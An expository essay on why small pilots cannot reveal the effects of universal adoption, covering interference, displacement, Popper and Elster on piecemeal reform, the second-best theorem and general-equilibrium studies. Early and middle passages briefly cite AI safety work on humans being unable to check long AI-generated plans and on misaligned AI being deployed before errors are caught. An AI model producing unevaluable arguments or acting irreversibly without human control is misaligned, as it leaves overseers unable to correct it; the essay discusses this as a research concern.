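# Transformations that cannot be tested locally before global adoption

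## What a pilot shows and what it assumes

A pilot tries a proposal with a limited group, place or time to help people decide whether to adopt it widely. For example, a school district might try a new timetable in two schools, or a hospital might try a new checklist on one ward. Pilots keep mistakes small, and they let people find out whether something works without first settling why. Karl Popper gave the classic defence of changing society this way, and Jon Elster gave a classic attack on relying on it. Some proposals are poorly suited to pilots. A world monetary system, a security treaty among all the major powers or a genetic change that children inherit may have effects that appear only once nearly everyone has adopted it, or only after generations. A small trial of such a change can reveal nothing, or suggest the opposite of what wide adoption would cause.

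The problem is more acute when the proposal comes from an AI planner, a system that proposes courses of action for people or other systems to judge and carry out. Eric Drexler, writing from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for organising powerful AI roughly so that generative models draft competing plans, critics help select among them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in increments while monitors guide its revision. In the later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans with AI advisers choose among the plans. A more modest arrangement of this kind may be in use soon, since the US Department of Transportation intends to have AI draft its rules, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* (2026).

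A committee might receive a plan to reorganise unemployment support across a continent. The argument for the plan runs to four thousand pages, and the committee's failure to find an error in it is little reassurance, because no member can follow it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human judge of AI output as "fast becoming the weak link" as that output grows longer, more complex and more strategically optimised. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that AI systems doing safety research may produce arguments that humans cannot evaluate. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most hopeful about research that people can check through experiment or formal methods. The latter two works concern AI safety research, but the committee would apply similar reasoning to its plan. It does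 not need to follow the argument if it can watch the outcome, so it proposes to try the plan in one town.

The result from the town carries over to the continent if four conditions hold:

1. Adopters and non-adopters do not affect each other.
2. The effect per person does not depend on how many people adopt.
3. The important effects appear within the trial, that is, among the people it covers and before it ends.
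4. The organisers can end the trial and undo what it did.

### Local and universal effects

Number the people in a population from 1 to n. A list z records who has adopted the change, with a 1 for each adopter and a 0 for everyone else, and Yᵢ(z) is person i's outcome when z is the list. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because only one list ever comes true and the rest stay hypothetical. Two averages over the whole population matter here:

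- Universal effect = average of Yᵢ(1, 1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0, …, 0)
- Local effect = average of Yᵢ(0, …, 1, …, 0) − Yᵢ(0, 0, …, 0), where the single 1 stands in person i's own place

The universal effect compares a world in which everyone adopts with one in which nobody does. The local effect is the effect of changing only person i's own entry. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, calls these the global-intervention and local-intervention effects, and illustrates them with a cramped, badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. A tenant who quits alone still breathes the neighbours' smoke, but the air clears if all the tenants quit.

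The two quantities differ when there is interference, meaning that one person's or place's adoption alters another's outcome. In the notation, Yᵢ(z) changes when somebody else's entry in z changes. Experimenters commonly assume that there is no interference. The usual form of this assumption comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, who took the phrase "no interference between units" from a 1958 book by Cox. *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018) points out that the universal effect then reduces to the ordinary average treatment effect. A good randomised trial can estimate that effect. When people do affect one another, the universal effect is still well defined, but the data generally cannot determine it without further assumptions, according to *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under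 Partial Interference* (2021). The committee can therefore define exactly what it wants to know, but cannot learn it from any town.

### Two hundred job seekers

Suppose the plan's main component is job coaching. The town has 200 job seekers and 100 vacancies, so each seeker has a 50% chance of a job. The committee picks 20 seekers at random and coaches them, and 16 of them (80%) find work. That leaves 84 jobs for the other 180 seekers, whose chance falls to about 47%. The committee compares 80% with 47% and reports a gain of 33 points. Had it coached all 200, employers would still have filled only 100 jobs, so the universal effect on employment is zero.

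The pilot was run properly. Of the 33-point difference, 30 points are a benefit to the people who received coaching, whose chance of having a job rose from 50% to 80%. The other 3 points come from harm to the comparison group. Six more coached seekers have jobs than would have without the coaching, but six fewer uncoached seekers do.

One might hope that a bigger pilot would uncover the problem. To see whether it does, suppose that a coached seeker's chance always stands to an uncoached seeker's chance as 12 to 7, which is the ratio in the pilot. Coaching one person alone would then lift that person from 50% to about 85%, a local effect of 35 points. For larger numbers the arithmetic gives:

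| Seekers coached | Chance with coaching | Chance without | Gap the committee reports | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 47% | 33 points | 100 |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | 26 points | 100 |
| 180 | 52% | 30% | 22 points | 100 |
| 200 | 50% | no one left | none to report | 100 |

The gap between coached and uncoached seekers shrinks as the committee coaches more people, but it stays above 20 points until there are no uncoached seekers left to compare. Comparing people within the town therefore never approaches the right answer.

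Counting all the jobs in town would reveal the displacement, and the committee could do that with 200 seekers but would struggle in a large labour market. If the same six lost jobs were spread over 18,000 uncoached seekers, each one's chance of having a job would fall by a thirtieth of a percentage point, too little for a survey to detect. The comparison group would then be practically unaffected, so the pilot would measure the local effect almost perfectly and look better by every ordinary standard of experimental quality, but it would be no closer to measuring the universal effect. Felton distinguishes interference among a trial's participants from interference in the population around them. If researchers recruit one student from each of many schools, the participants hardly ever influence each other, but each still spends the day among classmates who are not in the trial.

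The example is extreme because it assumes a fixed stock of vacancies, whereas coaching might help employers fill posts that would otherwise have stood empty. But in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) found something fairly close to it in France, where the gains from job placement assistance faded, came partly at the expense of other job seekers and left very little net benefit.

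Strictly speaking, the committee's lottery does not estimate the local effect either. It comes closest to what Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, call the expected average treatment effect. This is the effect of changing one person's entry while everyone else's stays where the lottery put it, averaged over all the ways the lottery could have come out. When the trial covers a small part of the population, nearly all those other entries are 0 and the difference from the local effect hardly matters. It matters more when the trial covers half the town, because the expected average treatment effect then depends on the share of people the organisers happened to treat.

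The example breaks the first two conditions together, but they are separate. Both would hold if each person's outcome depended only on that person's own entry, but one can also hold without the other. In the apartment building, giving up one's own cigarettes might bring the same benefit however many neighbours smoke. The effect per quitter would then be constant, but a trial on one tenant would still miss the benefit of cleaner air. The effect per person can also change with scale because the treatment itself changes. Twenty seekers get the best coaches in town, while two hundred get whoever is available. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort, 2025) treats this as a separate problem of hidden versions. People in two trials can all be recorded as "treated" even though the treatment differed between the trials, and the results will differ for that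 reason alone.

### When the sign is wrong

In the coaching pilot, the committee sees an effect where there is none. A pilot can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Aronow and his co-authors describe a household of two in which, unknown to the researcher, each person votes if and only if the *other* one is treated. The researcher flips a coin to decide which of them to treat. The treated person always stays at home and the untreated person always votes, so the measured effect is −1, the lowest possible value. But both would vote if both were treated, and neither would vote if neither were treated, so the universal effect is +1. If the researcher instead flipped a separate coin for each person, the measured effect would average 0.

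No real treatment behaves as neatly as the one in the household example, but Felton describes a similar pattern in social media. A teenager who quits alone escapes the harm of using the platforms but may lose touch with friends who do most of their socialising there, and could end up worse off than before. If the whole school quit, her friends would be free to meet her in person. Felton argues only that small effects in trials of individual quitters are poor evidence against a claim about what happened when nearly everyone joined, not that social media explains the decline in teenagers' mental health since 2012.

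The researcher could not tell from the coin-flip data that something was wrong, because in that design the treated person always abstains and the untreated person always votes, just as if the treatment put people off voting. Aronow and colleagues point out that, in general, a single trial cannot test whether its effects would stay the same under assignments that the trial never makes. Universal adoption is such an assignment for any pilot that keeps a comparison group. Evidence about it has to come from a different design or from an assumption about how people affect one another, and the committee in the town has neither.

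### Time, and the way back

A pilot can also stop too soon. Changes often have transitional effects while people adjust and settled effects that remain afterward, and a short trial mostly measures the transitional ones. This gap can be wide in social media trials, which typically last one to three weeks and recruit people who already use the platforms, often after years of doing so. To test the claim about teenagers, Felton would compare 14 years without social media followed by two years of use against 16 years without it. The actual trials come closer to comparing two years and three weeks of use against two years of use followed by three weeks off. Nobody knows in advance in which direction the longer comparison would change the result, because the benefit of quitting might build up over the years or the novelty might wear off in a month.

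A trial can also miss effects that occur outside its group of participants. If newspapers print gloomier stories because such stories spread well online, someone who quits social media still reads the gloomier paper. Felton notes that a trial could detect this only if it got a substantial part of a country to quit, and running it longer with the same few hundred people would not help.

The requirement that organisers can undo the trial differs in kind from the others. A pilot that breaks it may still produce an accurate number, but too late to inform the decision, because the people in the trial already live with the result. Stopping a trial also may not reverse its effects. Felton gives the example of a girl who develops a habit of measuring herself against others over two years of heavy use and keeps it after deleting her accounts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026),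 a survey of AI agents, holds that a person in charge of an agent must be able to pause it and restore a safe state, and that if the agent asks only after taking an irreversible step, "the interaction is notification rather than control". A committee that starts a pilot it cannot reverse is in much the same position as a person notified after the fact.

This bears on the committee's reason for wanting a pilot, since trial and error works only when people can survive and reverse the errors. Bowkis and colleagues observe that in most fields, iteration makes up for errors that reviewers missed, because later research or the behaviour of real systems reveals them. They think alignment research lacks the safe feedback loops that this requires, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone catches the mistake.

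### Which condition fails where

The conditions can fail independently, so fixing one may not fix another. In the job example, coaching every job seeker in some towns and none in others would solve most of the problem, but that design would not help with a change whose effects appear in grandchildren. Most of the cases below violate more than one condition, and the table lists the most serious failure in each.

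| Kind of case | Condition it breaks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Adopters and non-adopters do not affect each other | They compete for the same jobs and customers |
| Networks | The effect per person does not depend on how many adopt | A standard or convention pays only once enough others use it |
| Monetary systems | The important effects appear within the trial | The system works through expectations that a whole economy shares |
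| Treaties | The effect per person does not depend on how many adopt | One absent major power can cancel the benefit for all the others |
| The atmosphere | Adopters and non-adopters do not affect each other | Everyone lives under the same sky, whether they agreed to the test or not |
| Heredity | The important effects appear within the trial, and the organisers can undo it | Descendants carry the change after the trial has ended |

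## Popper's case for small trials and Elster's case against relying on them

John Stuart Mill made an early case for small trials in *On Liberty* (1859), where he asked society to tolerate "experiments in living". He wanted people to be free to take up unusual ways of life at their own risk, partly so that others could see how those lives turned out. Nobody knows for certain how best to live, and a society that permits only one way has nothing to compare it with. Mill's experimenters are individuals and small groups, and they mostly try things they can do without their neighbours' help, such as giving up meat, rather than things a household cannot do alone, such as adopting a new currency.

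### Popper's piecemeal engineer

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, applied a similar idea to institutions. He began *The Poverty of Historicism* and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* while teaching in New Zealand in the late 1930s and early 1940s, and called them his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Both works attack the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its course. Popper argued that the course of history depends partly on what people will come to know, and nobody can know today what people will discover only later. A government therefore cannot deduce the results of a great reform from a theory of history, and has to try things and watch what happens.

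Popper distinguishes two ways to reform a society. A utopian engineer draws up a blueprint for the whole society and rebuilds everything to match it, while a piecemeal engineer alters one institution at a time and corrects what goes wrong. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Popper writes that the piecemeal engineer "knows, like Socrates, how little he knows", and so compares the results he expected with those he got at every step.

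Popper prefers small reforms mainly because people can trace errors to their causes. If a government raises the school leaving age and truancy jumps the next year, officials would first suspect the new leaving age. If the government had also rewritten property law, closed the banks and replaced the courts that year, any of these changes, or some combination of them, could be responsible. Popper points out that officials could then blame a particular measure only by using knowledge they had before the experiment began.

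Popper also had a political reason. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, quotes him as saying that a blueprint for a whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Rulers who are fully committed to a blueprint tend to silence people who complain about it, which makes it hard for them to find out whether the plan is working.

Popper knew the objection that only large experiments are realistic. His opponents held that nobody could learn anything about a socialist country from socialism in a single factory or village, because the factory or village would still buy and sell in a capitalist country. The committee in the job-coaching example faces much the same problem with its town.

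Popper gave two answers. The first was that people have already learned a great deal about society from small experiments, such as opening a grocery shop or reserving a theatre seat after getting tired of queuing the last time. The second was that an experiment can affect a whole country and still be small in what it changes. A new tax or a new kind of insurance, for example, can leave the country's other institutions alone.

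The second answer is better, but it means that much of what Popper defended was not a pilot. Because a national sales tax covers the whole country, officials have no untaxed group for comparison and must judge the results against earlier years. The grocer example helps Popper's case less, because the grocer opens his shop in a town where suppliers, customers and rivals already know how shops work. He can learn whether the town will support one more shop, but not what would happen if a country without shops began to have them.

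### Elster's three gradients

Elster, in *The Possibility of Rational Politics* (1986), shares Popper's doubts about theory. Social scientists have partial theories, which predict what will happen if other things stay the same, but a large reform changes the other things too. In a note to a later version of the article, Elster (1987) quotes Tocqueville's astonishment at the French reformer Turgot, who drew up a plan with potentially immense consequences and proposed to adopt it that year or the next, as if it were a simple administrative matter.

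Elster parts from Popper over whether experience can make up for the missing theory. He compares stepwise reform to climbing a gradient. A walker in thick fog who wants to reach the highest ground can go uphill and stop when every further step leads down. This will bring the walker to the top of something, but it may be a foothill. Elster describes three gradients that a reformer might climb:

- On the policy gradient, the reformer introduces the measures in a package one by one, or moves a tax rate in small steps.
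- On the institutional gradient, the reformer tries the policy in a few firms, schools or towns before applying it to all of them.
- On the temporal gradient, the reformer uses early results to judge a policy whose main benefits should come later.

### Removing one fault out of two

For the policy gradient, Elster imagines someone who believes that competition is efficient and wants to abolish trade unions, employers' associations and all other organised economic groups. This person cautiously abolishes them in one sector first to see whether the promised benefits appear. But the benefits of competition in one sector may depend on competition in the others.

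Elster relies here on the theorem of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. Economists call an economy efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, and an economy must meet several conditions to be efficient. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one condition cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer best. Meeting one more of them may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged.

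A made-up paint industry shows how this can happen. One firm makes all the paint in a country. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and does 40 of pollution damage to other people, for which the firm pays nothing. The keenest buyer values a unit at 140, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the last. If the firm makes Q units, buyers value them at about 140Q − Q²/2, while production and pollution together cost 60Q. The net benefit to the country is therefore 80Q − Q²/2, which is highest at 80 units. The industry has two distortions, a monopoly and unpriced pollution, and the government can remove either or both:

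| What the government does | Units made | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 3,000 |
| Splits the monopoly into competing firms | 120 | 2,400 |
| Charges the monopoly 40 per unit for pollution | 40 | 2,400 |
| Does both | 80 | 3,200 |

The monopolist makes less paint to keep the price high, which also reduces pollution. Competing firms would sell paint at 20 and make far too much of it. A pollution charge without competition would reduce the monopolist's output, which is already too low. A government that tried either policy alone would correctly measure a loss of 600 and abandon the policy, so it would never find the gain of 200 from adopting both.

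The trap depends partly on the size of the steps. If the government capped the monopolist's price and lowered the cap gradually from 80, it would see the net benefit rise until the price reached 60. Output would then be 80 units and the net benefit 3,200, the same as with both reforms. The government would not need to know the theory or charge for pollution. A pollution charge, however, would do harm from the first small step. The theorem therefore shows that improving one part of a system need not improve the whole, but it does not show that stepwise reform usually fails. Reformers who understand how the parts interact can sometimes find a sequence of steps that works.

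Elster thought Eastern Europe might run into this problem, because markets in consumer goods, or even in machinery, might disappoint without financial markets. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *The Transition to a Market Economy* (1992), described a related failure in the late Soviet Union. Some firms could pay market prices while state firms still had to pay fixed ones, so the freer firms bid materials away from state firms that needed them more. China also ran market prices alongside planned ones, but its officials did more to make suppliers meet their planned deliveries first, and its economy grew. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that enforcement made the difference. But it suggests that the same partial reform can help or harm depending on an institution the reformer left unchanged.

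### A few worker-owned firms among ordinary ones

Elster illustrates the institutional gradient with firms that their workers own and control. Suppose a country lets a handful of such firms start up and compares them with ordinary companies. He gives four reasons why the comparison might mislead.

The first is novelty. People who know they are in an experiment may work harder than they would if the arrangement were commonplace. Social scientists call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied working conditions in the 1920s and 1930s.

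Self-selection can also make a small trial misleading. The first worker-owned firms might attract unusually skilled and committed people, which would make the pilot look too good, or restless risk-takers with little practical sense, which would make it look too bad.

Outsiders may also discriminate for or against the firms. A bank used to ordinary companies might refuse to lend to a cooperative, while sympathisers might rescue it in a crisis. Neither would necessarily continue if all firms were cooperatives, because banks would have to lend to cooperatives or to nobody, and sympathisers could not rescue every firm.

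The last reason is externalities, meaning effects on others that a firm does not pay for or get paid for. A cooperative that trains its workers loses the benefit when they leave for an ordinary company. If every firm were a cooperative that trained its workers, each would also gain workers trained by others. Externalities can also favor isolated cooperatives. If cooperatives are good at copying but bad at inventing, a few can do well by copying ordinary companies, but an economy made up only of cooperatives would have little to copy.

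Better design could reduce some of these problems. A longer trial would let the novelty wear off, and choosing by lot which existing firms to convert would remove most of the self-selection. Discrimination and externalities are harder to deal with because they depend on the rest of the economy, which would still consist of ordinary firms. Converting every firm in one region would help much more if workers, loans and ideas mostly stayed inside the region.

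### Early results and lasting ones

A reformer may mistake a new institution's transitional effects for its lasting ones. Elster argues that the two differ partly because institutions help shape people's goals. Workers who have spent their careers taking orders may run a cooperative badly at first, even though people who grew up in cooperatives might run it well. Elster therefore holds that one should judge a new institution by how it works with the preferences it eventually produces, whereas early results reflect preferences formed under the old one.

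Tocqueville made the same distinction between the effects of becoming democratic and the effects of being democratic. The turmoil that follows the fall of an aristocracy is weak evidence of how citizens will behave after a century of elections.

Early results can also make a change look better than it is. Elster imagines one system that is better at building up resources and another that is better at using them. A country that switches from the first to the second does better for a while because it makes good use of the resources it inherited. Citizens voting on the switch after five years might approve it by a large majority, but the country may end up worse off when those resources run out.

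Even after everyone has adjusted to it, a system can do badly at any given moment and well over the long run. Elster cites Tocqueville and the economist Joseph Schumpeter for the idea that some waste in the present may be a condition of later growth. Patents, for example, keep the prices of new medicines high. A country that abolished them would get cheaper medicines almost at once, but some new medicines would never be invented, and that loss would take many years to show.

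### Avoiding disasters and finding the best

Elster concedes that stepwise reform is "a good recipe for avoiding disasters". But he objects that it will also prevent many valuable reforms, because a reformer who stops whenever results get worse can never achieve an improvement that requires them to get worse first. How much this matters depends on the stakes. A town that settles for a mediocre timetable loses little and avoids much worse ones, but a country that wants to leave a bad monetary system may lose a great deal by refusing to accept a difficult year.

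His own argument about time suggests that the concession is too generous. A country that is using up its inheritance sees good results at every step until it is too late to go back. The same is true if harm begins only above a level of adoption that the early steps do not reach. Stepwise reform protects people from disasters that show warning signs while reformers can still turn back.

Elster concludes that a society seeking the best arrangements by trial and error might have to run large experiments over long periods, since small ones are "simply too inconclusive". Popper's argument about tracing errors applies fully to such experiments. Universal adoption shows only one side of the universal effect, since nobody sees how the same years would have gone without the reform. In a thirty-year experiment on a whole society, the effects of wars, inventions and changes in the birth rate would be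 mixed with those of the reform. Although a small trial may measure the wrong quantity, a single large one may not show how much of what happened was due to the reform. Elster gives good reasons to distrust small trials, but he does not show that large ones would be more conclusive.

### Justice in place of prediction

Elster responds to the uncertainty by looking for a different reason to act. Popper's method needs something similar, since a reformer who learns which measures work still has to decide what ends they should serve. In *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, Cornelissen (2014) argues that Popper separates facts from decisions so strictly that he cannot explain how people might choose ends rationally, and that this makes his distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering hard to maintain.

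Elster asks why citizens would agree to be guinea pigs in an experiment whose benefits might come much later, if at all. He thinks people will put up with the hardships of a transition if they see the principle behind it as fundamentally just. He believes the main reforms of the previous hundred years came about this way.

Elster's first case is the vote. Defenders of property and literacy requirements claimed that excluding some people would lead to better decisions. Elster replies that even if they had been right, they could not coherently have argued this to the people they wanted to exclude, because explaining to people that they cannot understand politics assumes that they can understand the explanation. His second case is the welfare state, which he thinks is more than mutual insurance. A person born blind could never have bought insurance against blindness, because it had already happened.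 The welfare state supports that person anyway, because citizens think it unfair to let people suffer for bad luck at birth.

History only partly fits this account. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867, 1884, 1918 and 1928, so even a reform that owed much to arguments from justice went forward in steps. Women in New Zealand voted in national elections from 1893, and people elsewhere could see that its politics survived. This was a fairly good test for other countries because electorates are national, so the effects of universal suffrage in New Zealand did not depend on whether women in Britain could vote. A world monetary system cannot be tested this way because there is no second world to try it in.

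Calculation also played a larger part in some reforms than Elster's thesis suggests. Bismarck introduced compulsory health insurance in Germany in 1883 partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Elster discusses a similar explanation for the extension of the vote, that governments gave way to keep their legitimacy. He replies that a government loses legitimacy only if people already think its conduct is wrong. This is a good reply about the vote, but it works less well for health insurance, which workers may welcome simply because it pays their medical bills.

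Moral conviction can also lead people to adopt a reform that turns out badly. Campaigners in the United States won a national ban on alcohol, which took effect in 1920, and the country repealed it in 1933 after seeing the results. Elster might answer that the ban was based more on a view about virtue than on justice. But its supporters felt much the same certainty as people who seek reform for the sake of justice, and it did not help them foresee bootlegging.

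Elster's thesis can also be tested against the predictions he drew from it. He expected four of five proposals for economic reform to fail because they lacked a simple and compelling basis in justice. The four were Swedish funds that would gradually buy up firms on behalf of wage earners, a scheme to spread inherited property widely, a guaranteed income for everyone, and a system that would pay workers a share of their firm's income instead of a fixed wage. He thought the fifth, full workers' control of firms, would eventually win because hierarchy at work is as degrading as hierarchy elsewhere.

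Elster's four predictions of failure were roughly right, although he noted in 1987 that Sweden had adopted a modified version of the funds. A later government abolished them in the early 1990s. But most radical proposals fail, so predicting failure is not much of a test. His prediction about workers' control was bolder, and the record so far does not support it, since worker-owned firms are still a small minority in most democracies about forty years later. He may yet be right, because he expected a long process with setbacks and gave no date.

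### Gaus on distant social worlds

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the American political philosopher Gerald Gaus gives a careful reply to reformers who pursue a distant ideal rather than nearby improvements. He pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, where societies with similar institutions lie close together and the height of each point shows how just that society would be.

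An ideal is useful to reformers only if the landscape is somewhere between smooth and completely jagged, where the way to the highest ground may lead downhill first. If the landscape rose smoothly to one summit, they could reach it by making one improvement after another, without an ideal. If it were completely jagged, they could not find the summit, because they could learn nothing about a society's neighbours from knowing that society.

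This is close to Elster's picture of foothills and higher peaks, but Gaus adds a claim about knowledge. People understand societies like their own fairly well, because they can reason from institutions they have seen at work. The less a society resembles theirs, the more its institutions interact in ways that nobody has observed, and the harder it is to estimate reliably how good that society would be. Reformers who pursue a distant ideal may therefore have to give up an improvement they understand for one that may not exist. Gaus thinks it is tyrannical to ask living people to make that sacrifice.

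Gaus's argument also limits how far Elster can rely on an appeal to justice. Gaus holds that a society's justice depends partly on how its institutions work together in practice, so people who agree on a principle may not know whether adopting it everywhere would produce a just society. Suppose workers have a right to control their firms, as Elster believes. If worker-owned firms then hired fewer people to protect their existing members' incomes, some young people might be left without jobs. Whether the resulting society was more just would depend partly on how many were, and Elster hoped to avoid such predictions. His position is strongest for rights such as the vote, which people may be owed almost regardless of the consequences, and weaker for a currency or a security treaty, which is valuable mostly for its effects.

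Gaus's argument runs into difficulty because people may misjudge how far a society is from their own. Opponents of votes for women often predicted the ruin of the family and the state, as though the reform led to a very distant society. After women got the vote, parties, parliaments and elections in most countries worked much as before. Reformers can also underestimate the distance, when a small change in the rules leads people to behave in ways nobody foresaw. Gaus's advice to prefer nearby improvements is therefore hardest to apply where people most need it, since they may not learn how far a reform has taken them until they have adopted it.

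## Market effects that shrink or vanish when everyone takes part

A government that wants more young people to attend college might pay part of their tuition. To predict how many more would attend, economists usually compare attendance in places where fees already differ. That estimate can be accurate for one student or one small town but far too high for a country, because it leaves out the effect of additional graduates on what employers pay. One more graduate doesn't change graduates' pay, but a million more would lower it, and some of the people the subsidy had attracted would decide that a degree was no longer worth getting.

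Economists call this a general equilibrium effect because it works through prices, wages and other quantities that move only when many people change their behavior at once, so a pilot leaves them roughly unchanged.

### Tuition subsidies and graduate wages

Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, estimated how wrong the usual forecast would be. They built a model economy in which older workers retire as younger ones arrive. People differ in learning ability and initial skills, and they choose whether to go to college and how much to save. Employers treat graduates and non-graduates as different kinds of labour and combine both with capital. They fitted the model to the US economy of the mid-1980s, then simulated a $500 increase in the tuition subsidy, paid for by a proportional tax.

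The usual method implicitly holds wages fixed, and on that assumption the subsidy raised college attendance by 5.3%. When wages could adjust, attendance rose by only 0.46%, less than a tenth as much. The subsidy drew 237 of every 10,000 people into college with fixed wages, but only 24 with adjusting wages. In the second case, another 3 of every 10,000 stayed away who would have attended if there had been no subsidy, because lower graduate wages and higher taxes cost them more than the subsidy was worth.

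A simplified model of the feedback shows how lower wages can undo so much of the subsidy's effect. Let x be the final percentage rise in attendance, and suppose that each 1% rise lowers graduate pay by enough to cut attendance by k%. The subsidy alone adds 5.3%, so x = 5.3 − kx, which gives x = 5.3/(1 + k). A final rise of 0.46% corresponds to a k of about 10.5. The value of k can be this high because even a small percentage cut in pay can cost a graduate more over a forty-year career than a $500 subsidy is worth.

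The timing depends on what students expect. If they foresee the fall in graduate wages, attendance hardly rises even at first. If they assume today's wages will last, the early response is much closer to the fixed-wage estimate. In that case, a government could adopt the subsidy nationally, see attendance jump for several years and conclude that the pilot's estimate was right.

Heckman and colleagues also simulated a much larger subsidy of $5,000. People who would have gone to college anyway lose about $7,700 in lifetime earnings because graduate wages fall, and they also pay higher taxes. The subsidy offsets both losses and leaves them about $400 better off. People who never go to college gain about $9,500 because their kind of labour becomes scarcer, but the new taxes cancel out the gain. Neither group shows what wages would have been without the policy, because the policy changed the wages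 of both.

The tenfold gap comes from a model, and nobody has tested it by giving the subsidy to a whole country. The gap persisted when the economists tried other tax schedules and let tuition costs rise with enrolment, but those checks kept the model's basic structure. The gap depends heavily on how easily employers can replace graduates with non-graduates. If they could do so freely, graduate wages would hardly move and the usual forecast would be about right.

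The model becomes even more speculative when it compares extremes. With wages fixed, a degree raises a worker's earnings by about a third. When the economists compared a world in which everyone has a degree with one in which nobody does, earnings differed about sixfold, so the universal effect can also be larger than the local one. But no data show what the first graduate in a country would earn. Heckman and colleagues note that some of these comparisons would have had no defined value if they had let a skill become infinitely valuable as it disappeared.

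### Varying the share who take part

Heckman and colleagues needed a model because they had one national labour market to study. Researchers who have many separate markets can vary the share of people who take part in each. Such an experiment has a saturation design, and it works as follows:

1. The researchers divide a country into areas that are as close as possible to separate markets.
2. They randomly give each area a share, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
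3. Within each area, they randomly choose which people to treat until they reach that share.
4. They compare untreated people in areas with different shares. Any systematic difference between these people must come from the treatment of others.
5. They compare average outcomes for whole areas. If no area reached 100%, they extend the trend to that point.

In a simpler cluster design, researchers treat everyone in some areas and nobody in others. They can then directly measure the effect of treating everyone in an area, but cannot tell how much of it came from people's own treatment and how much from the treatment of others.

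The tuition arithmetic shows what a saturation design can uncover. Imagine five areas that graduates never leave, each with the same feedback from wages as in the simplified calculation. The government offers the subsidy to a different share of young people in each, and college attendance changes by these percentages:

| Share offered the subsidy | Among those offered it | Among everyone else | In the whole area |
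|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no one | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | +4.1 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| 50% | +2.9 | −2.4 | +0.2 |
| 75% | +1.7 | −3.6 | +0.3 |
| 100% | +0.5 | no one | +0.5 |

The gap between the two groups is 5.3 points in every area that contains both, so a comparison within one area misleads, as it did in the job-coaching example. Researchers can see the problem only by comparing areas, because attendance among people without the offer falls as the share of people with the offer rises.

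### Job placement in France

Crépon and colleagues used this design in the French study that found very little net benefit from job placement assistance. They grouped 235 areas, each served by one public employment office, into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned each area a different one of the five shares from 0% to 100%. The programme was for people under 30 with at least a two-year degree who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. A private agency offered each of them a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week. The agency received most of its fee only if the client found a lasting job and kept it.

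Eight months later, job seekers with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those without one in the same areas. This would have counted as a success in an ordinary trial, but people without an offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no programme. The net gain for those with an offer was therefore about 0.4 points. That estimate is too imprecise to put much weight on, since the harm to the others was statistically significant only at the 10% level. For fixed-term contracts of more than six months, the harm was 1.3 points and not significant.

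Other results make displacement more believable. Untreated graduates lost more where they competed mainly with other graduates and where the labour market was weak, as one would expect if employers had a limited number of posts to fill. Some standard theories of unemployment predict no displacement, because in them employers open more posts when job seekers search more effectively.

The design worked less well for measuring how displacement changes as more people are treated, which matters most for extrapolation. Displacement should have left untreated people worse off as the share of treated people rose, but Crépon and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They think the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

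Even the 100% areas were far from universal adoption. Only 35% of those offered the programme enrolled, and graduates competed with many ineligible job seekers. If graduates made up a fifth of the people looking for the same jobs, the programme would have coached about 7% of those people in a 100% area. The researchers had no data on the ineligible job seekers, who may also have lost jobs to people in the programme.

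### Cash transfers in Kenya

In France, part of the measured gain came from other people's losses. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. The researchers sorted the villages into 68 groups and randomly made 33 of them high-saturation groups, where two-thirds of the villages received money. In the other 35 groups, one-third did. Within the villages that received money, the roughly one-third of households with thatched roofs were eligible.

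In the villages that received them, the transfers came to more than 15% of local economic output during the busiest year. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that received no money were spending 13% more, roughly the same gain as recipients had at the time. A researcher who compared recipients with their neighbours would have found almost no difference and might have concluded that the money had done little good.

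The recipients spent much of their money at local businesses, which then paid more in wages. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of transfers added about $2.50 to the local economy. They cautiously suggest that businesses could sell more without raising prices because they had spare time and equipment. The average non-farm business served fewer than two customers an hour, and a mill owner waiting for customers could easily grind more grain.

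The Kenyan results also count against a common cluster design in which researchers treat some whole villages and assume that the others are unaffected. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, and business revenue depended mostly on how much money reached the surrounding area, whether or not the business's own village received any. Researchers using the common design would have compared treated villages with untreated ones that were also gaining from the transfers nearby.

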